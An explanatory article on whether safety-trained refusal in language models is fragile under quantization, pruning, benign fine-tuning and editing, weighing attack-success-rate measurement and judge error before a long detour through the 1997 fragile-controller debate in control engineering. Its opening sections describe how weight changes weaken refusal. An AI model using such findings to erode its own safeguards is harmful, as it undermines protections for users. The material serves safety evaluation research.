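# Are finely tuned safety behaviors fragile to small weight changes?

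## What is being asked, and how fragility is measured

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one fragment at a time. Their weights are the learned numbers that determine what they compute. Developers train most public models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud. This training comes late and changes the weights only slightly compared with earlier training. Other people then often change the weights again, to make the model smaller or to adapt it to a particular job. Researchers have reported that these later changes can weaken refusal while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact.

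For example, *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test. The model answered 10.7% of them at first, and 21.0% after each of its weights was stored in 4 bits. Its average accuracy on eleven tests of general ability fell from 67.8% to 65.3%, a loss that someone using the model to draft emails would probably never notice. Whether ten points of refusal is a bigger loss than two and a half points of accuracy depends partly on how the losses are measured.

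### How a model comes to refuse

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment (or token) of text in a very large corpus. It learns grammar, facts and programming this way, and also a good deal about fraud and poisons. Even a small research model needs a lot of text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used 600 billion tokens for a model with 1.7 billion weights. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but has no settled habit of refusing requests.

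Safety training usually comes next, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training, or both. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the answers they want, including refusals, and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. They do this by minimizing the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y after prompt x. Preference training uses pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a separate reward model to those labels, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the labeled pairs.

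A few hundred training examples can change how often a model answers harmful prompts. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 that answered 6.2% of the harmful prompts in their test. Training it on 256 further examples reduced that to zero.

### Four ways the weights change afterwards

Any change to the weights after safety training is a weight perturbation, whatever its purpose. Four kinds come up in ordinary use.

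Quantization stores a network's weights, and sometimes its activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes as it runs), in fewer bits, which rounds each number to a nearby value. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

Pruning makes a model smaller by setting some weights to zero or removing whole components. Engineers usually choose what to remove using a score that estimates how much each weight matters on a sample of text.

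Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data, such as school mathematics or everyday instructions. The data contains no refusals, so the training objective doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse.

Model editing means changing a few chosen weights to alter one fact or behavior. The person making the edit wants everything else to stay the same, and has to check whether it did.

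### Counting refusals

Researchers usually measure safety behavior by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. A lower ASR means safer behavior. The term comes from research on deliberate attacks, but researchers also use it when there is no attack. Since a test may contain hundreds of prompts, they use a program, called the judge, to assess each response, so the ASR's reliability depends on the judge's accuracy.

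Early judges were crude. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used 100 prompts and counted a success whenever the response lacked typical refusal phrases. Later work mostly uses a trained classifier or a second language model, and these judges disagree. When Liu and colleagues cut both weights and activations to 4 bits, they measured an ASR of 25.7%, 37.0% or 41.3% on the same prompts, depending on which of three scoring methods they used. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that dedicated classifiers and language-model judges err in opposite directions. For a classifier that flags too many responses, it proposes multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that human labels confirm. This does not correct for harmful answers that a judge misses.

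A judge with constant errors would still allow comparisons of a sort, but the errors need not be constant. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected ASR as

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where α is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The ASR comes out at 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other, because the errors lean toward false alarms in the first case and toward misses in the second. With unequal errors the ranking can even reverse, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out.

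This matters for weight perturbations because the original and altered models may write differently. Suppose the original model refuses concisely and answers 1% of harmful prompts, and the judge labels all its responses correctly. After compression, the true rate is still 1%, but the refusals ramble and the judge mistakes 4% of them for compliance. The measured ASR rises to 1% + 0.04 × 99%, or about 5%, even though safety is unchanged.

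A response counted as compliance may just be rambling. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) checked for this by marking a response as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. In a small model quantized to 4 bits, the share of incoherent responses rose from 3% to 42% as measured compliance also rose. One such response, to a request for an insult, kept repeating itself about insinuation. A model in that state no longer refuses, but it also can't help with anything harmful.

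A low ASR can also mislead, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a model that refused 100% of harmful prompts after harmless fine-tuning, but whose refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. Sam and colleagues guard against this by also giving the model ordinary requests and sorting the replies into helpful, unhelpful, partly refused and fully refused.

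An ASR also depends on the prompts and the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found supposedly harmful prompts that asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering those is not a safety failure. If a prompt counts as a success when any of K attempts produces a harmful answer, a prompt with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^K, which is 98% at K = 392. Two ASRs are comparable only if both models had the same prompts, number of tries and text-generation settings.

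### Four points or fivefold

A hypothetical model answers 1% of harmful prompts before quantization and 5% after. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test with four options per question falls from 70% to 66%.

| | Refusal of harmful prompts | Accuracy, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 99% | 70% |
| After | 95% | 66% |
| Points lost | 4 | 4 |
| Successes lost, as a share | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| The same, counting only successes above chance | 4.0% | 8.9% |
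| Growth in failures | 5 times | 1.13 times |

The two losses are equal in percentage points. Counting failures shows that unsafe answers rose fivefold while errors barely increased, whereas counting surviving successes shows that accuracy fell proportionally more. All of these calculations are correct, so the choice of measure should depend on its purpose. An operator who expects a million harmful requests cares about the fivefold rise, but supporting the claim that refusal is intrinsically more delicate than other abilities requires a scale on which equal damage looks equal.

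The row about chance is there because guessing earns 25% on a four-option test. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes this problem with MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and rescales every score between its lowest and highest observed value before comparing. Rescaling removes the floor set by guessing, but it also makes a complete collapse look the same size on every test, regardless of how far the score could fall.

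A fivefold rise may also be noise. On a test of 100 prompts, it could be a rise from 1 harmful response to 5. Treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so the rise is only 1.7 standard errors. With the same rates on 500 prompts, it would be 3.7 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting standard errors and clustering them when questions come in related groups, such as harmful prompts sorted by category. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also argues for pairing, which means comparing the two models prompt by prompt so that the difficulty of the prompts cancels out. Without pairing, a test of 164 questions has a standard error of 4 points at 50% accuracy.

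### Three questions that need different controls

"Is safety fragile?" runs together three separate questions, and evidence for one often gets quoted as evidence for another.

One question is whether small weight changes reduce safety at all. The test compares the altered model with the unaltered one under the same prompts, judge and settings, and includes a check for garbled text. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes earlier findings on quantization after training as inconclusive, and cites one report that moderate quantization may even improve resistance to harmful prompts.

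Safety behavior is disproportionately fragile if it falls more than other abilities when the weights change. Testing this requires capability scores from the same altered model. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measures refusal and text quality on each quantized model, and flags a "hidden danger" when quality stays within two points of the original, or improves, while refusal falls by ten points or more. The rule is a sensible warning to anyone who tests only for quality. It is weaker evidence of disproportionate fragility, because it compares two points on one scale with ten on another, and a quality score may be insensitive to damage.

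Psychologists face this problem with patients. *Windows to the soul*, an article on vision research, explains that people with schizophrenia do worse on practically every task, so a poor result on one task is weak evidence of a specific deficit until researchers have separated it from the general one. In *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition*, the experimenters checked that their spatial and verbal memory tests were equally difficult and equally sensitive to change before concluding that anxiety harmed one kind of memory more than the other. For language models, the nearest equivalent would be a capability test that the original model passes about as often as it refuses harmful requests, say 99% of the time.

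The tests should also use the same format. Agnihotri and colleagues saw uneven losses when a model wrote its answers, but no clear unevenness when it only ranked given options. The opening Llama comparison sets written refusals against standard accuracy tasks, many of them probably multiple-choice, so some of the gap may come from the format.

Safety may fall after a weight change because the training behind it was narrow, meaning few examples of one kind. Testing this requires two versions of a model, one with narrow and one with broad training in the same behavior, that both undergo the same weight perturbation. Comparing safety with general knowledge cannot settle the question, because the two differ in many other ways. Guo and colleagues come close to the required test by giving the same harmless fine-tuning to models with no extra safety examples, with 256, and with about ten thousand.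 But the ten thousand are all refusals of toxic prompts, so the amount of training varies more than its breadth.

They also train models narrowly on something other than safety, such as science questions, before the same harmless fine-tuning. This test works only if the narrow training taught the skill, but their Llama model's score on the science questions fell from 92.6% to 90.9% after that training.

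Sam and colleagues test the broadest form of safety training. They mix refusals and commentary on harmful material into pretraining, starting at the outset, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%, and then fine-tune every version on the same school mathematics. An earlier start also means more safety data in total, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

### How much change a model can tolerate

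ASR measures the result of one particular weight perturbation, but explanations of fragility usually concern how much the weights can change before a behavior fails. There are three ways to define that amount.

One is an average over random changes. Let θ stand for all the weights and f(θ) for the loss on safety examples, which is high when the model gives refusals a low probability. Liu and colleagues define

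Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ),

where v is a random vector with independent standard normal entries, ρ sets the size of the noise and E is the average over draws of v. Despite the name, a larger value means less robustness. For small ρ the formula has a simple reading. The slope of the loss averages out, because v points uphill as often as downhill, and what remains is ρ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures of f, where curvature (or sharpness) is how fast the loss bends upward along a direction. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, derive the same result for a more general version.

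Rounding moves each weight to a grid point, pruning zeroes the weights with the lowest scores, and fine-tuning follows the slope of another loss, so the changes made in deployment are not random noise. A second measure is therefore the loss under the actual operation, f(Q(θ)) − f(θ), where Q is the quantizer, the pruning method or the training run. This is the number an operator needs, but it holds only for that operation. To compare such directions with random ones, Chen and colleagues rescale the change from fine-tuning to the length of a random change and track the benchmark scores along both. The scores of written answers tend to stay flat over some distance and then drop suddenly, while scores based on probabilities decline smoothly. A rise in Rob(θ) may therefore leave the ASR unchanged.

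The third measure is the length of the smallest change, in any direction, that makes the behavior fail, for instance by pushing the ASR above a chosen limit. It can differ greatly from the average over directions. If a model has a million directions, ten with curvature 1 and the rest flat, the average curvature for a random step is 0.00001. A step of the same length along one of the ten raises the loss 100,000 times as much. Nobody can try every direction in a large model, so a search gives only an upper limit on the minimum. A lower limit requires a mathematical guarantee that no smaller change alters the prediction, and *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) cites one method for obtaining such guarantees.

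Finding the "smallest" change requires a way to measure size, and the answer can depend on how the weights are scaled. Suppose two weights that multiply each other both equal 1. An error of 0.1 in the first changes the product by 10%. If the weights are rescaled to 0.1 and 10, the product is the same, but an error of 0.1 in the first now doubles it. Real networks allow many such rescalings, and Andriushchenko and colleagues handle them by measuring each change relative to the size of the weight it affects. The problem hardly affects a comparison of refusal and accuracy on one altered model, because both face the same change. It does affect comparisons between models with different training. It also arises for controllers, the rules that keep machines such as aircraft stable, because the fragility reported for them in 1997 concerned how small an error in their coefficients could make them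 fail.

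## The dispute over fragile optimal controllers

Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, warned that several respected design methods could produce controllers that fail when their own coefficients are very slightly wrong. Other engineers disputed this for the next ten years, and much of the disagreement was about how to measure a small error. Understanding it requires some mathematics of feedback, mostly arithmetic with polynomials.

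### How feedback keeps a system stable

An electromagnet with a constant current can't hold a piece of steel in mid-air. The pull strengthens as the steel gets closer, so a slight drift up makes the steel jump to the magnet and a slight drift down makes it fall. A controller can keep the steel in place by measuring the gap and adjusting the current many times a second. Engineers call the system under control (here the magnet and the steel) the "plant" and the loop from measurement to correction "feedback".

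For small movements, linear differential equations describe many plants well. A transfer function is shorthand for such an equation. It is a ratio of two polynomials in s, where multiplying a signal by s means taking its rate of change. The plant in Keel and Bhattacharyya's first example was

G(s) = (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2),

which stands for y″ − y′ − 2y = u′ − u, where u is the input and y the measured output. With no input, y can change as e^(pt) for each root p of the denominator. The roots are −1 and 2. The motion e^(−t) dies out, but e^(2t) doubles every 0.35 seconds, so the plant is unstable on its own.

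A controller has a transfer function too. One that stabilizes this plant is

K(s) = (12s + 12)/(s − 7).

Its input is y and its output, with the sign reversed, is the correction u. Combining the two equations eliminates u and leaves the closed-loop polynomial, whose roots govern the motion of plant and controller together:

(s − 1)(12s + 12) + (s² − s − 2)(s − 7) = s³ + 4s² + 5s + 2.

The polynomial s³ + 4s² + 5s + 2 equals (s + 1)²(s + 2), so its roots are −1, −1 and −2 and every motion dies out. A root with a positive real part would mean instability. We can also test a cubic without finding its roots. The loop is stable exactly when all four coefficients are positive and the product of the middle two exceeds the product of the outer two. Here 4 × 5 is well above 1 × 2.

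Engineers traditionally use two margins to judge how close a loop is to instability. The gain margin is the range of factors that can multiply the controller's output without making the loop unstable. Multiplying the output by k changes the closed-loop polynomial to s³ + (12k − 8)s² + 5s + (14 − 12k). The constant term reaches zero at k = 7/6, or about 1.17, and the test on products fails at k = 0.75, so the gain margin runs from 0.75 to 1.17. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees, with 360 to a cycle. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, put it at 10.2 degrees for this controller.

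Those margins are thin. In their lecture slides *Control System Synthesis*, Kergus and Åström (2020) list the classical requirements as a gain margin above 5 decibels (a factor of about 1.8) and a phase margin above 45 degrees. But this plant is unusually hard to control. Any linear controller that stabilizes it must itself be unstable, and none can give it a phase margin above 39 degrees.

### The 1997 warning

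Keel and Bhattacharyya examined four methods that choose a controller by minimizing a single number. H2 design minimizes the average size of the response to random noise. H-infinity design minimizes the largest amplification at any frequency, and l1 design minimizes the highest peak that a disturbance of limited size can cause. The fourth method, μ-synthesis, refines H-infinity design to guard against several specified errors in the plant model at once.

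"Robust" in control engineering usually means tolerant of errors in the plant model. Designers tend to assume that the controller itself will be exact. In *Digital Controller Implementation and Fragility*, Istepanian and Whidborne (2001) say this assumption is usually reasonable because uncertainty about the plant matters most. But no real controller is exact, because resistors and capacitors differ from their nominal values, digital hardware rounds numbers, and engineers adjust settings on site.

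Keel and Bhattacharyya showed by examples that all four methods could produce controllers so fragile that "vanishingly small" changes in their coefficients destabilize the loop. They added that this fragility usually appears as extremely poor gain and phase margins, and that other design methods might share the problem.

Their measure was the relative parametric stability margin. Write the controller's coefficients as a vector p, find the shortest change Δp that makes the loop unstable, and divide its length by the length of p:

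ρ̄ = min ‖Δp‖ / ‖p‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. This is the third kind of tolerance from the previous section, the smallest change in any direction, and for a controller engineers can compute it exactly. The closed-loop polynomial depends linearly on the controller's coefficients. As those coefficients change, its roots move continuously, so a root can become unstable only by crossing the imaginary axis, at s = jω for some frequency ω (j is the square root of −1). Requiring a root at jω gives two linear equations in Δp, and a standard formula gives their shortest solution. The margin comes from the shortest solution over all frequencies, unless an even smaller change makes the polynomial's leading coefficient vanish.

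### Two percentages for one controller

The margin for the controller (12s + 12)/(s − 7) can be calculated by hand. The controller first reaches instability at ω = 0, where the constant term of the closed-loop polynomial becomes zero. That term is currently 2, which is twice the 7 in the controller's denominator minus the constant 12 in its numerator. The smallest change that makes it zero raises the numerator's constant to 12.4 and lowers the 7 to 6.2, a change of length √(0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.894. The coefficients 12, 12, 1 and −7 form a vector of length 18.4, so the margin is 0.894/18.4, or 4.87%. The master's thesis *Controladores Robustos H∞ Não Frágeis* (Moreira, 2002) reports the same figure.

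It is tempting to read 4.87% as the error that each coefficient can tolerate, but the destabilizing change consists of a 3.3% error in one coefficient, an 11.4% error in another and none in the remaining two. To find what every coefficient can tolerate at once, let each err by up to a fraction r of its own size. In the worst case the constant term becomes

14(1 − r) − 12(1 + r) = 2 − 26r,

which reaches zero at r = 1/13, or 7.69%. Nothing else fails sooner. At that r the two middle coefficients are each at least 2.46, so their product is at least 6.06, while the product of the outer two is at most 4.31. The controller therefore tolerates any combination of errors below 7.69%.

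Fragility arises here because the constant term is a small difference between larger numbers, and modest percentage errors in those numbers can reduce it to zero. If the term were 1,002 − 1,000 instead of 14 − 12, the tolerance would be at most 0.1%.

A further problem with dividing one length by another is that the result depends on the units. If an engineer measures time in tenths of a second, s becomes 10s and the same controller is written (120s + 12)/(10s − 7). The shortest destabilizing change still has length 0.894, but the coefficient vector now has length 121, so the relative margin drops from 4.87% to 0.74% even though the machine hasn't changed. The tolerance of 7.69% stays the same because it compares each error with the coefficient it affects. Andriushchenko and colleagues used the same remedy for rescaled network weights.

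### Mäkilä's objections

P. M. Mäkilä, a control engineer in Finland, responded to the paper the next year in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"*, which the journal printed with a reply from Keel and Bhattacharyya (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). Mäkilä objected that engineers already knew about the problem, that the examples were poorly chosen, that a different optimization criterion would easily fix the problem, and that a different implementation would too. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all four objections.

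According to Moreira, Mäkilä considered the examples unrealistic and fragile robust controllers rare. The complaint about the examples has some merit, since the first plant is not typical: no stable controller can stabilize it. But the plant and the criterion both came from a standard textbook, *Feedback Control Theory* by Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, and a reader who followed its method could have arrived at the same kind of controller.

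The last two objections imply that some criteria and some implementations produce fragility, since otherwise changing them would not cure it. It remained unclear whether the examples were as fragile as the published percentages suggested, and if so, why.

### 1.46 × 10⁻¹³%, or 6.58%

The smallest relative margin, 1.46 × 10⁻¹³%, came from a controller for a magnetic suspension much like the one described above. The controller was designed by μ-synthesis and has fourteen adjustable coefficients, ranging in size from about 1,500 to about 8 × 10¹⁷. If each coefficient had to be accurate to within that margin, no electronic parts would be precise enough to build the controller.

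Moreira and Basilio found that nearly all of the destabilizing change falls on one coefficient, which drops by about 1,179 from 1,468, an 80% error. No other coefficient changes by more than 0.0001%. The published figure is so small because it is the 1,179 divided by the length of the whole vector, which is about 8 × 10¹⁷ because of the largest coefficients. Moreira had found the same pattern in another example, where the destabilizing change altered one coefficient by 98% and the others by less than 0.1%. According to the thesis, such large errors hardly ever happen in practice, because imprecise components and rounding normally cause small ones.

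Moreira and Basilio replaced the measure with the one used by hand above, the largest r such that the loop stays stable whenever each coefficient errs by less than a fraction r of its own size. The 1997 measure is the radius of the largest sphere around the design that contains no destabilizing controller, while the new one gives the size of the largest such box, with sides proportional to the coefficients. At each frequency, they use linear programming (minimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints) to find the smallest r that would allow a root on the imaginary axis. The smallest r over all frequencies is the tolerance. A second method checks 32 families of polynomials that together determine whether the whole box is stable. Both methods use exact conditions for stability, so they must give the same tolerance.

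They applied this to all the examples from 1997 that use continuous time, and to a corrected version of the first:

| Example from 1997 | Relative margin | Error each coefficient tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Largest upper gain margin | 0.000021% | 0.0377% |
| 1. Same, corrected controller | 0.000086% | 0.14% |
| 2. Arbitrary first-order controller | 7.21% | 11.17% |
| 3. Weighted H-infinity design | 1.16% | 4.34% |
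| 4. Magnetic suspension | 1.46 × 10⁻¹³% | 6.58% |
| 6. | 0.00037% | 0.98% |

For the suspension, the two measures differ by a factor of 4.5 × 10¹³. Rounding every coefficient to four significant binary digits changes each by at most 6.25%, so the loop would stay stable even with rounding this coarse. An earlier thesis, *The robustness of H-infinity control* (1999), similarly found that these methods produce rather robust controllers, provided that errors in the leading coefficients stay below the destabilizing value.

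The choice of measure doesn't explain all of the fragility, however. Under the better measure, the first example still tolerates changes of only 0.0377%, or 0.14% after correction, and the sixth tolerates less than 1%. Ordinary resistors are often accurate to 1% or 5%, so a circuit built from them could easily exceed these limits.

### Maximizing the wrong thing

*Fragility and robustness puzzles* (Mäkilä, 1999) corrected the first example. According to Moreira and Basilio, it showed that the original controller was based on an inaccurate intermediate calculation. The correct controller is third-order, meaning its polynomials go up to s³. It tolerates nearly four times as much error as the original, but that is still only 0.14%, so the mistake was not the main cause of the fragility.

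The controller was fragile mainly because of its design goal, an upper gain margin of 3.5, which meant that the loop had to stay stable if the amplification rose by any factor up to 3.5. The theoretical limit for this plant is 4. The goal did not require the loop to tolerate any drop in amplification, and the resulting loop becomes unstable when the amplification falls to 0.9965 of its design value.

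A poor gain margin means poor tolerance of coefficient errors. If every coefficient in the controller's numerator is a fraction r too small and every one in its denominator is a fraction r too large, the errors multiply the gain by (1 − r)/(1 + r). Setting this equal to 0.9965, the corrected controller's lower gain limit, gives r = 0.18%, close to the actual tolerance of 0.14%. The uncorrected controller's lower limit was 0.9992, which allows an r of at most 0.04%, and its measured tolerance was 0.0377%. The fragility is real, but checking the traditional margins would have revealed it before anyone built the controller.

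The plant allowed a design further from instability. The corrected loop is stable for gains from 0.9965 to about 3.5 times the design value. Multiplying the controller's output by 1.87 would put the gain near the middle of that range, where it could fall by nearly half or rise by nearly 90% before the loop became unstable. The original design was at the bottom of the range because the design criterion counted only the distance to the upper limit.

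Moreira and Basilio instead maximized a combined gain and phase margin, which counts movement in both directions. This is also an H-infinity problem, and its solution is the simpler controller

(4027s + 4037.5)/(s − 3023).

Its gain margin runs from 0.75 to 1.50, its phase margin is 19 degrees, and it tolerates errors of 14.2% in every coefficient. The hand method also gives 14.2%. The s² coefficient of the closed-loop polynomial is 4027 − 3023 − 1 = 1003, and errors of a fraction r can reduce it by up to 7051r, so it can reach zero at r = 14.2%. H-infinity optimization therefore gives a tolerance a hundred times larger under one criterion than under the other for the same plant.

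The third example had a less obvious fault. The designer minimized the largest amplification after applying a weighting function, (s + 0.1)/(s + 1), which makes some frequencies count more than others. Moreira and Basilio prove that in problems of this kind each zero of the weighting function becomes a root of the closed-loop polynomial. Here that root is −0.1, close to the stability boundary at 0. When they changed the weighting function to (s + 0.2)/(s + 1), the root moved to −0.2 and the tolerance rose from 4.34% to 7.69%. The constant term again explains the increase, because it went from 120 − 110 to 140 − 120.

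Optimality alone doesn't cause thin margins. An older method, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), produces optimal controllers for plants in which sensors measure every internal variable. Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, explains that these controllers remain stable if the gain rises without limit or falls by half, and that they have a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. LQG, the version for plants where the controller has to estimate some variables from noisy measurements, has no such guarantee. In *On the Fragility of High-Dimensional Controllers*, a short paper submitted to a 1998 conference, Abdallah and Pérez-Gonzalez (2012) compare the 1997 finding to LQG, whose controllers worked only if the plant matched its model, until engineers modified the method to restore the margins.

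### What remains of the warning

Moreira and Basilio conclude that the fragility comes from unsuitable criteria and poorly chosen weighting functions rather than from H-infinity optimization. Their evidence supports this for the examples they reworked, but they did not rework the sixth example, which has a tolerance of 0.98%, and their table leaves out discrete-time designs. They also don't set a threshold for calling a controller fragile. They call the worked controller, which has a tolerance of 7.69%, non-fragile, although its gain margin is barely 17% on one side.

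That controller also provides some support for the other side. It is the exact optimum for tolerating additive error in the plant model. The second controller in the table, which Keel and Bhattacharyya presented as arbitrary, is about 25% worse at that goal but tolerates coefficient errors of 11.17% instead of 7.69%. Moreira and Basilio answer that their 14.2% controller beats it, and that the "arbitrary" one is a near-optimal solution to the same problem. Both points are correct, but the exact optimum is still the more fragile of the two. Moreira found the same trade-off by searching nearby controllers, where accepting a 25% worse result raised the relative margin from 4.87% to 8%. Optimizing to the limit does increase fragility, though far less than the original examples suggested.

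Fragility also depends on how the controller is implemented, as Mäkilä had said. Engineers can build the same transfer function by storing the coefficients of a polynomial, as the companion form does, or by chaining together simple stages, each with its own root. When roots coincide, the first method can be far more sensitive to errors. For example, (s + 1)¹⁰ has a constant term of 1 when multiplied out. An error of one part in ten billion in that term moves the roots by 0.1, because 0.1¹⁰ is one ten-billionth. The same relative error in one of ten separate stages would move one root by one ten-billionth.

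Mäkilä, a critic of the original paper, came to agree that the usual checks could miss fragility. In *Fragility and robustness*, Paattilammi and Mäkilä (1999) studied the problem on the headbox of a paper machine, the part that spreads pulp onto the moving wire. They advise against the companion form even after a good robust design, and warn that several standard rules of thumb may fail to reveal fragility. In *On stability, robustness and fragility*, Mäkilä (2001) adds that it is not enough in general to limit the sensitivity and complementary sensitivity functions, two standard measures of a loop's response, to ensure robustness.

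Better hardware can make digital controllers more fragile if it is used to sample faster. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1998), in *Stability margins and digital implementation of controllers*, varied how often the controller takes a measurement and found that the tolerance for coefficient errors often shrinks as the rate goes up. This is probably because fast sampling pushes roots together. Over a millisecond, a motion e^(−t) is multiplied by 0.999 and e^(−2t) by 0.998, so the digital controller has to represent two nearly equal numbers. With slow sampling, the coefficient margin can be large even though the actual system becomes unstable between measurements.

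It is less certain whether fragility grows with the number of coefficients. Abdallah and Pérez-Gonzalez argue that it does, because the volume of a ball with a fixed radius shrinks toward zero as the number of dimensions grows. Digital hardware can store only controllers that lie on a grid, so if the acceptable controllers lie in such a ball around the optimum, the chance that the hardware can store any of them also shrinks. This argument is weak because the ball contains only the controllers that are certain to be stable whatever the direction of the error, and the stable region may extend far beyond it. For the magnetic suspension, with fourteen coefficients, the ball implied a tolerance of 1.46 × 10⁻¹³%, while the box gave 6.58%. Still, high order remained a concern for Keel and Bhattacharyya, who published a tutorial on the subject, *Robustness and fragility of high order controllers*,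 in 2016.

According to Abdallah and Pérez-Gonzalez's summary, the 1997 paper also suggested two remedies. One was to use simpler controllers with fewer coefficients. The other was to include errors in the controller's coefficients in the optimization and accept a compromise between optimality and fragility. Although Moreira and Basilio criticize the paper, they regard the research on non-fragile design that followed as its main contribution.

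## How controllers are designed to tolerate errors in their own settings

Engineers have two main ways to protect a controller from errors in its coefficients. They can design the controller to work despite those errors, which usually reduces performance somewhat. Or they can rewrite the same controller with equivalent coefficients that are less affected by rounding.

### Putting the error into the design

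The simplest controllers multiply the state of the plant, a list x of variables such as positions and speeds, by fixed gains K to get the correction u = Kx. The hardware applies slightly different gains. Engineers call the error additive, written K + ΔK, if its maximum size is the same whatever the gain, and multiplicative, written K(1 + δ), if the maximum is a percentage of the gain.

A resistor with a 5% tolerance causes a multiplicative error. In a computer, the kind of error depends on the number format. Fixed-point arithmetic spaces the available numbers evenly, so rounding causes additive errors. Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so its rounding errors are multiplicative, as Whidborne and Gu show in *Optimal Finite-Precision Controller and Filter Implementations Using Floating-Point Arithmetic*.

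A plant with one variable is enough to show how the design changes. Suppose x grows on its own according to x′ = x + u, and the correction is u = −kx. The loop is stable if k is above 1. A linear-quadratic design, the kind behind the LQR controllers of the previous section, minimizes the total of x² + u² over time, which penalizes both deviation and effort. Starting from x = 1, that total is

(1 + k²) / (2(k − 1)).

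The cost is smallest at k = 2.41, where it also equals 2.41. Suppose the actual gain can be up to 50% above or below the chosen value. In the worst case, it falls to 1.21 and the cost rises to 5.93. If the designer chooses k = 3.10 instead, the cost is 3.10 at both extremes. This choice nearly halves the worst-case cost, while the cost without error rises only 4.6%, to 2.53.

The best gain depends on the kind of error. With an additive error of up to 1.21, which is half the original gain, the best gain is k = 2.86 and the worst-case cost is 2.86. Raising the gain is more attractive here because doing so doesn't increase the error.

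### One guarantee for every allowed error

With several variables, a designer can't try every combination of errors. Designers usually use a Lyapunov function instead, V(x) = xᵀPx, which works like a measure of energy in that it is positive everywhere except at rest. If V falls at least as fast as the cost accumulates for every allowed error, the total cost can't exceed the starting value of V. Engineers call this upper limit a guaranteed cost and choose K and P together to make it as small as possible.

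The requirement on V is a matrix inequality. When the unknowns enter it linearly, it is called a linear matrix inequality, and finding the best solution is a convex problem, so every local optimum is global and standard software finds it reliably. The requirement isn't linear at first because it multiplies P by K. The standard trick is to replace them with X = P⁻¹ and Y = KX. The problem stays linear if all the gains err by the same fraction, because K(1 + δ)X equals (1 + δ)Y. If each gain has its own error, a matrix of errors appears between K and X, and the substitution no longer makes the problem linear.

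*Robust non-fragile LQ controllers* (Abdallah, Famularo and colleagues, 1998) reaches the same conclusion for plants with one input. Its method gives a convex problem only when every gain drifts by the same percentage, which is a serious restriction. Such a drift just changes the overall amplification, so the method protects the gain margin. It doesn't cover unequal errors, which can upset a small difference between large coefficients, as in the controllers of the previous section.

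The method was tested on a standard benchmark, two unit masses joined by a spring whose stiffness can vary between 0.5 and 2. The ordinary design had gains of −2.79, 1.79, −2.37 and −0.10 and a guaranteed cost of 1.54. A second design allowed the gains to drift by 10% either way. Because the requirement is linear in the uncertain quantities, it only had to be checked at the four combinations of extreme stiffness and extreme drift, which gave four inequalities. The new gains were −3.09, 2.09, −2.64 and −0.04, and the guaranteed cost was 1.70, about 10% higher. A designer who finds such an increase too large can reduce the tolerated error and try again.

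The 1.54 is a limit for exact gains and the 1.70 is a limit for gains that may be wrong, so the 10% difference reflects a wider guarantee. In the one-variable example, the corresponding figures are 2.41 and 3.10, but the tolerant controller achieves only 2.53 when its gain is exact. A test using one fixed energy function could confirm the original benchmark controller's stability only up to a drift of 10%. A less cautious test, in which the energy function varies with the parameters, confirmed it up to 78%, so the first result did not mean the controller was close to failure.

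Other engineers extended H-infinity design in the same way. This method limits the largest amplification of a disturbance. Yang and Wang's *Non-fragile H control for linear systems with multiplicative controller gain variations* finds controllers that keep the loop stable and the amplification below a set limit for all allowed percentage errors. For additive errors, Yang, Wang and Lin's *H control for linear systems with additive controller gain variations* derives a condition that becomes the standard one when the errors are zero, so the ordinary design is the special case of perfect hardware.

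The problem gets much harder when the controller measures only some of the plant's variables and each of the controller's coefficients can err independently. Yang and Che describe the search for the best H-infinity controller in this setting as non-convex and NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. The number of combinations of extreme values to check also doubles with each uncertain coefficient, so twenty coefficients give over a million. Designers therefore often settle for conditions that are sufficient but stricter than necessary, and may give up some performance for tolerance they didn't need.

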